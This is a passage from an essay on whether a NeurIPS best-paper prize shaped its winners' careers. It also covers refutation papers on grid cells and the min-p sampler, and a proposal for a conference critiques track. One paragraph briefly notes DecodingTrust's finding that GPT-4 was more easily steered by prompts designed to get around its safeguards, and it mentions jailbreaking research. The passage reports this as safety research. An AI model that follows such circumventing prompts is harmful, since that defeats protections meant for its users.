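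That makes six items before the award and five after it. Miranda chose what to include, and a line in a presidential report isn't equivalent to a news story, so the totals are a poor measure of reach. He lists nothing about the paper from July 2023 to January 2024, and then five items in three months. This second wave of attention, soon after a major prize, is the best sign in the record that the prize had an effect. AIhub's interview is the clearest case, since Miranda describes it as an interview about the award-winning paper. Quanta's article is less clear, because a dispute among well-known researchers was newsworthy without the prize.

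Schaeffer's public appearances fit either explanation. Imbue's introduction credits him with the mirage paper and other refutations but does not mention the prize. In the published highlights of the conversation, he explains what he thinks the paper contributed but does not discuss what winning did for him. His research group also left the award out of both biographies, and his own list of papers mentions it only in a two-word label beside the entry. None of this shows that he thought the prize unimportant, but his own account does not help measure its effect.

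### A second award on the same day

DecodingTrust, which won the benchmark prize at the same conference, makes the effect even harder to isolate. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for problems such as toxic output, stereotypes and leaks of private information. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safeguards, perhaps because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

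Schaeffer was the tenth of DecodingTrust's 19 authors in the list Globerson and colleagues give. A tenth author usually gets much less credit than a first author, so the mirage award probably mattered more to him. But from that day on he could call himself a co-author of two prize-winning papers, one about how researchers measure abilities and one about whether widely used models are safe. His 2024 papers on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training, are closer in subject to DecodingTrust than to the mirage paper. An employer or collaborator impressed by his NeurIPS record might have had either paper in mind, or both.

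Koyejo also co-wrote both papers. Miranda did not co-write DecodingTrust, so he shared the mirage paper's award but not the second one, which makes him a partial comparison.

### What happened to the co-authors

Miranda began working with Koyejo as a doctoral student at the University of Illinois in 2018 and started at Stanford in September 2022. He completed two summer internships at IBM Research before the mirage paper. In October 2023, before the award, he became a consultant to Morph Labs, a company that worked with him on software for mathematical proofs, and he held the job until December. He was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Web Services from June to September 2024.

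Miranda's Amazon internship may not have resulted from the prize. He also gave an invited talk on emergent abilities at Amazon Research in 2023, and his CV does not give the month, so the talk could have come before the award. If it did, people at Amazon already knew of him through the paper, though not necessarily the people who hired him.

He has since concentrated on AI for formal mathematics, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He spoke about emergent abilities at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2025 and at Hong Kong Baptist University in January 2026, and at both he also gave a talk on using proofs to check AI-written programs. In 2026 Math Inc. offered him a fellowship for his work on mathematics, but he declined it. He was still being invited to speak about the mirage paper more than two years later, but most of his recent recognition is for other work.

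On his CV, Miranda describes the NeurIPS award as "top 0.4%" of submissions and adds that only two main-track papers won. These statements don't match. Two of about 13,300 papers is 0.015 percent, so his percentage makes the prize sound about 27 times less selective than it was. A share of 0.4 percent would be about 53 papers, which is closer to the 77 papers (0.6 percent) that the conference chose for talks.

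Schaeffer and Miranda had the same adviser and shared the award, but Schaeffer kept working on scaling and evaluation while Miranda moved toward mathematics. The award therefore did not lead its winners into the same kind of work. Comparing their careers can't establish the value of DecodingTrust or of being first author, because the two men also had different interests and experience before 2023.

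Koyejo was already an assistant professor in May 2023, and he has remained a co-author on much of Schaeffer's work. The effect of one award is harder to see in a professor's career, since universities base promotion decisions on years of research, teaching and supervision.

### Whether the dispute cost Wei his standing

The award could have hurt Wei most, because his 2022 paper was the mirage paper's main target, but his work remained central to the subject. Researchers tested his claims with new metrics in 2024, and in 2026 others were still describing his definition before giving their own results.

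Frequent citation alone is weak evidence of agreement, because citations can be critical. But several groups found jumps of the kind Wei had described, and Schaeffer himself said in 2024 that emergent abilities might exist. The dispute seems to have made Wei's question better known without settling it against him. Citations are poor evidence of how the dispute affected his prospects with employers.

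The mirage paper was also a mild refutation, because it disputed the interpretation of published results and did not accuse anyone of collecting or reporting them incorrectly. Having an interpretation disputed is much less damaging to a researcher than having their data turn out to be wrong.

### How someone could measure the effect

Comparing Schaeffer's career before and after the award can't show whether the award affected it, because doctoral students usually become more productive and employable with time. Measuring the effect would require knowing how his career would have gone without the award. Nobody can observe that, so researchers who study such questions compare groups of people.

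Grants offer a good opportunity for this. A funding agency gives each application a score and funds those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in merit, so if their careers later diverge, the grant is a likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It fails if applicants on either side of the cutoff differ in some other way, for example because the agency makes exceptions for favored applicants.

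A similar study of conference prizes would need the committee's ranking of the papers it considered. NeurIPS named two winners and two runners-up in the main track but published no scores. The runners-up are the closest comparison group, but because they were honored too, comparing them with the winners would measure the value of a first prize over a second, which may be small. The groups are also connected, since Rafael Rafailov, first author of one runner-up, wrote two papers with Schaeffer and Koyejo in 2024.

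Researchers could instead use first authors whose papers the conference chose for talks but gave no award. They would match each winner with people who had similar publications and internships before the prize, then compare how the two groups changed afterward. Suppose that similar students also appeared on 4 papers led by others in one year and 10 in the next. Schaeffer went from 4 to 13, so only 3 extra papers would be left to explain. The prize would still be only one possible explanation for those, because the committee may have picked the winners for promise that a publication list doesn't show.

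The small number of winners is another obstacle. If half of comparable researchers got a job at a major AI laboratory within three years, and a prize raised this to 60 percent, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With two winning first authors a year, it would take almost two centuries to have enough winners. If the prize raised the share to 80 percent, about 40 people per group would be enough, but that would still take about 20 years. Including prizes from other conferences would take less time but mix awards of different prestige.

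Even a perfect study would give an average, from which one can draw only a limited conclusion about a single winner. Let p₀ be the chance of getting a certain kind of job without the prize and p₁ the chance with it. If the prize never hurts anyone's chances, then among winners who get the job, the share who would not have got it otherwise is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

A rise from 10 to 20 percent gives a share of 50 percent, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent, also 10 points, gives only 11 percent. Since p₁ can't exceed 1, the share can't exceed 1 − p₀, so the prize is less likely to have made the difference for someone whose prospects were already good.

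By December 2023 Schaeffer had a DeepMind internship, first-author papers at major conferences, a widely discussed preprint and possibly an internship at Meta. Even without the prize, his chance of eventually getting a research job at some large AI company was probably high. If it was 70 percent, the prize could have been decisive for at most 30 percent of winners like him. The chance of getting a job at one particular laboratory without the prize would be much lower, so the prize could have been decisive for a larger share.

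## Refutation as a line of work, and the proposal for a conference track

The mirage paper is a *refutation*, meaning a paper whose main result is that a published claim is wrong, unsupported or overstated. Eighteen months after it won its prize, all three of its authors signed a proposal for a new conference track. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argued that critics of published work have nowhere good to publish, and that the big conferences should open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for them. The prize might suggest the opposite, that machine learning rewards such work. Schaeffer's own experience offers some support for both views. He was writing refutations before the prize and continued afterward, with mixed results.

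### Grid cells, 2022

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal stands at any of many places that form a triangular grid across the floor. Neuroscientists connect them with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. A 2018 paper in *Nature* and two NeurIPS papers, from 2019 and 2021, reported that artificial networks trained on path integration develop similar cells without anyone designing them in. If the task alone is enough to produce grid cells, that would help explain why brains have them.

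Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, at NeurIPS in December 2022, a year before the award. In their track proposal, Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the argument as being that researchers had subtly built the grid cells into the networks through their design choices, and that the task had not produced them. The mirage paper similarly traces something others had called emergent to researchers' own decisions, in this case about how to score a network.

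That summary gives only the critics' side. *Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025), a paper on grid-like codes, cites the critique alongside *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators*, whose title suggests that grid cells appear only under some conditions. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether the networks that do develop grid cells resemble the brain. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued in a 2023 preprint that these networks do not, because the necessary design choices contradict known properties of the biological circuit.

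Schaeffer did not claim that networks can't form grid cells. He lists a paper at NeurIPS 2023, the conference that gave him the award, in which he and his colleagues produced grid cells with a different training method. He lists two further critiques of the earlier work, from November and December 2023, only as preprints.

NeurIPS accepted the 2022 paper even though it refuted two papers the conference had selected as spotlights. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post mainly about a later dispute, Schaeffer (2025) recalled that people accused him of incompetence and laziness when he failed to reproduce the published results. By his account, he submitted the refutation only after his adviser at the time had removed him from the lab, and once it appeared, more than a dozen researchers told him privately that they had also failed to reproduce the work. None of them had helped to correct the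 record in public, which is the problem he later wanted a conference track to solve.

### What min-p does

The later dispute began when a Stanford doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on *min-p*, a new way of choosing a language model's next token. The student came to suspect that all such methods perform about equally well, and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to present. He took the problem to Schaeffer.

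A *sampler* is the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Basic sampling draws from the whole vocabulary. The popular *top-p* method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that moves with the model's confidence. It keeps a token v if

P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

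where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and p_base is a setting, usually 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of them. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8 percent and keeps only one. If the most likely token had only 10 percent, the cutoff would fall to 1 percent and many more tokens would survive.

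The rule should help most at high temperatures, which flatten the probabilities and make unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a sentence about rainbows should continue with the word "light". The model assigns that word a probability of 98 percent at temperature 1, but only 34 percent at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises the probability to 38 percent and min-p raises it to 81 percent.

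Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and diversity of text, citing human ratings, standard benchmarks, a language model's judgments, and figures on how many programmers had adopted the method. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which selected it for a talk. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, June 2025) concluded that none of the four kinds of evidence supports the claim.

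### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues had reported scores for min-p and top-p. Their data also contained scores for basic sampling, a third of the total, which the paper did not mention. They added those scores after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed this out. In the study, 54 participants rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10. These are the averages for the high-diversity setting, on which the min-p team had told its critics to concentrate:

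| Temperature | Rating | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 | Diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers in every row. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of them at the usual 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5 percent among the 12 tests, so each must be significant at about 0.4 percent. Only the comparison with basic sampling on quality at temperature 3 met that threshold.

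The original paper had reported a significant advantage for min-p because it pooled all the settings into a single test. Half of those settings were meant to give low diversity, and in these top-p used p = 0.1, which usually leaves only the most likely token. The three stories were therefore nearly identical, and participants rated their diversity at about 2. Min-p beat top-p by an average of 3.2 points in the low-diversity settings and by 0.4 points in the high-diversity ones. The pooled result therefore came mostly from comparisons with a top-p setting that few people would choose for writing stories.

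This is a serious flaw, but the critique also overstates its own finding. Its abstract says the reanalysis "demonstrates" that min-p did not outperform the other samplers, although min-p has the highest average in all six rows of the table. A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal, and the Bonferroni correction makes small real differences harder to detect. The ratings are about as consistent with a small advantage for min-p as with no advantage.

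Neither side can learn much more from these ratings, because every participant read the same three stories for each setting. With 54 readers, their average rating is fairly precise, but three other stories from the same sampler might have been better or worse. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this in the revised paper.

They also ran a second study with longer stories and new settings, and wrote that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that min-p led only under conditions where every sampler scored worse than it did elsewhere, so a user who wanted the best stories would have had no reason to choose it. They also believed that one of min-p's scores, published as 7.80, should have been 5.80.

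### Benchmarks and adoption figures

To test the benchmark claims, Schaeffer and colleagues ran 18 models on the GSM8K math problems at 31 temperatures and with up to six settings per sampler. The experiment and a repeat of it took about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. They then compared the samplers' best scores when each had the same number of settings to try.

Equal numbers of tries matter because the best score tends to rise with more tries. If two samplers are equally good and their scores vary at random, one with twice as many tries will have the best score two times in three. In the tests with a language model as judge, min-p had about twice as many tries as top-p and ten times as many as basic sampling.

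With equal tuning, min-p did no better than the other sampling methods. The min-p team objected that most of the models needed a different prompt format, although the critics had copied their format from the team's published instructions. In a repeat of the test with the new format, min-p came out ahead on two of 12 models.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for each sampler's best score at any temperature. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at the same temperature, because users often pick a temperature first. On their GSM8K test, Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 18.4 percent of the problems with min-p and 0.7 percent with top-p at temperature 1.5, but 35.2 percent with min-p and 36.1 percent with top-p at temperature 0.7. Someone who wants correct answers will use the lower temperature, where the choice of sampler hardly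 matters. Min-p is useful to someone who needs a high temperature for another reason, such as variety. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore mostly tested min-p where it was least likely to help, though they allow that it may sometimes have a benefit at high temperatures.

Some of that benefit is also less impressive than it looks. At temperature 3, Mistral 7B scored 24.6 percent with min-p and 0.5 percent with top-p on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Min-p kept the model producing valid answers, but they were no better than guesses, which would score 25 percent.

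The judge's scores were even closer. Each score is the percentage of comparisons a sampler won against basic sampling, so 50 is a tie. The paper reported 52.01 for min-p, although another setting had given 50.14, and 50.07 for top-p, although another had given 50.43. Min-p leads by 1.6 points if both samplers get their higher score, but top-p leads slightly if min-p gets its lower score instead.

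The adoption figures were plainly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had written that 54,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used min-p, and that these projects had collected 1.1 million "stars", or bookmarks. They had searched for "min-p", which also finds unrelated projects. Eight of the leading language-model projects had only 453,000 stars combined. Three of the four reviewers, and the area chair who oversaw them, had praised the method's adoption.

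### How the min-p team and the conference responded

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures, added the missing scores and raised top-p's result to 50.43. They thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for "constructive discussions". They still conclude that min-p is better in quality and diversity, and they cite independent tests by other developers that broadly agree. For their new adoption claim, they count the stars of the software packages that offer min-p, about 668,000. Most people who starred those packages may never have used min-p, but the revised paper describes the figure as evidence of availability and potential.

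Schaeffer welcomed the corrections but objected to how the team made them. Several came after ICLR had accepted the paper, so the reviewers never judged the published version. The team described the changes in a public comment, which he considered incomplete.

Schaeffer still listed the critique as under review in April 2026, under a new title, *Turning Down the Heat*. That status may be out of date, as it was for the 2024 forecasting paper.

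Despite the dispute, Andreas Kirsch, one of min-p's authors, co-wrote Schaeffer's September 2025 paper on whether a well-known scaling law is robust. Kirsch has been a critic too, and the track proposal cites as evidence his difficulty publishing a failed replication.

### The case for a track

Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the same month as the min-p critique, which they offered as a sample submission. Its 14 authors argue that conferences will always let some bad papers through. Reviewers either volunteer or are required to serve, have only a few weeks, and get little for careful work beyond free registration for the best of them. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up.

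Journals can print corrections or force a retraction, but most machine learning conferences have no such procedure, which leaves critics with poor options. One researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. ICLR allows public comments during review, but they carry little weight. Schaeffer used one to complain that a 2025 submission had left out contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the submission, but someone overruled the decision and the conference accepted the paper as a spotlight.

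According to the proposal, authors can ignore criticism of a flawed paper until people lose interest, because the paper has the authority of peer review and a blog post criticizing it does not. An unchecked accusation on social media can also damage someone whose work is sound. Peer-reviewed critiques would be fairer to both critics and authors.

Three of the proposal's five main examples are disputes in which its own authors took part: grid cells, priority in optimization, and *model collapse*, the claim that models degrade when they learn from the output of earlier models. They therefore know these disputes first-hand but also have a stake in them. They acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce.

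### Rules and safeguards

Reviewers in the new track would judge whether a submission is rigorous, addresses a central claim and helps later research, and how much it changes the field's understanding of influential work. Critics would have to write about the research and not the researchers. The conference would check that the original authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond, and it would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes. Reviewing might not be anonymous, since the evidence often includes public exchanges between the two sides.

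These rules are meant to discourage petty or hostile submissions, which the proposal treats as a serious risk. It also acknowledges that a refutation can be wrong. One group of researchers attacked a defense against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. As a remedy, the proposal suggests several rounds of exchange between reviewers and authors.

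If conferences have too few good reviewers for ordinary papers, as the proposal's diagnosis holds, they will struggle to staff a track that needs slower and more expert reviewing. The rules would also exclude submissions that only challenge attribution, even though the optimization dispute, one of the disputes that motivate the proposal, is largely about whether a prize-winning paper had repeated an eight-year-old result.

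Critics can also say that important refutations already get into the main track. The proposal's answer is that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under attack, or connected with it. It cites the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because organizers thought the main track gave people too little reason to do that work. It does not discuss the risk that main-track reviewers would start sending refutations to a separate refutations track and that the field would come to regard them as a lesser kind of paper, whereas the mirage paper competed for the main prize against work of every kind.

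According to Miranda, NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its 2025 position paper track and selected it for a talk, although the proposal criticizes NeurIPS among other conferences. The selection does not commit the organizers to following the paper's recommendation.

### Whether the prize was an exception

The mirage paper is an obvious counterexample to the proposal's complaint, but Schaeffer and colleagues cite it only once, in a list of papers that accept earlier results and dispute their interpretation. They never mention its award. Their example of a prize-winning critique is a 2021 study, which found that many supposed advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were not improvements.

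The prize was not unique, but two examples are weak evidence of how refutations are usually treated, because nobody sees the ones that reviewers rejected or that discouraged researchers never wrote. Even neutral judges would sometimes choose a refutation. If 2 percent of accepted papers were refutations, the chance of at least one refutation among two winners a year would be about 4 percent in any year and 33 percent over ten years. The true share is unknown, so the award can't show whether the judges favored refutations, disliked them or treated them like any other papers.

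Conference decisions are also noisy. According to the proposal, NeurIPS rejected a paper in 2024 that ICLR named a best paper in 2025, with its main contributions almost unchanged. Another committee might not have given the mirage paper an award.

The proposal's only figure on the rewards for refutation is that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 percent as many citations as the original. This comparison is harsh, because researchers cite an influential paper for many reasons and a critique of it for only one. If the original had 2,500 citations, the critique would have 50, which is more than many ordinary papers ever get. It would be fairer to compare the critique with other papers of similar length, age and venue.

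The kind of refutation probably matters too. The mirage paper disputed only an interpretation and offered a formula that other researchers could use. The min-p critique is about one team's omissions and statistics, and mainly finds that a new method is no better than the old ones. In his post about min-p, Schaeffer wrote that questioning published work has "almost no personal upside", and he hesitated to name the people who had helped him in case it harmed them. His remark makes more sense as a description of disputes with named colleagues over their data than of refutation in general, since the mirage paper won him a prize.

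The proposal suggests starting with a pilot. If the organizers also labeled the refutations submitted to the main track, they could compare their acceptance rates, scores and prizes with those of other papers to find out whether reviewers treat critics worse.
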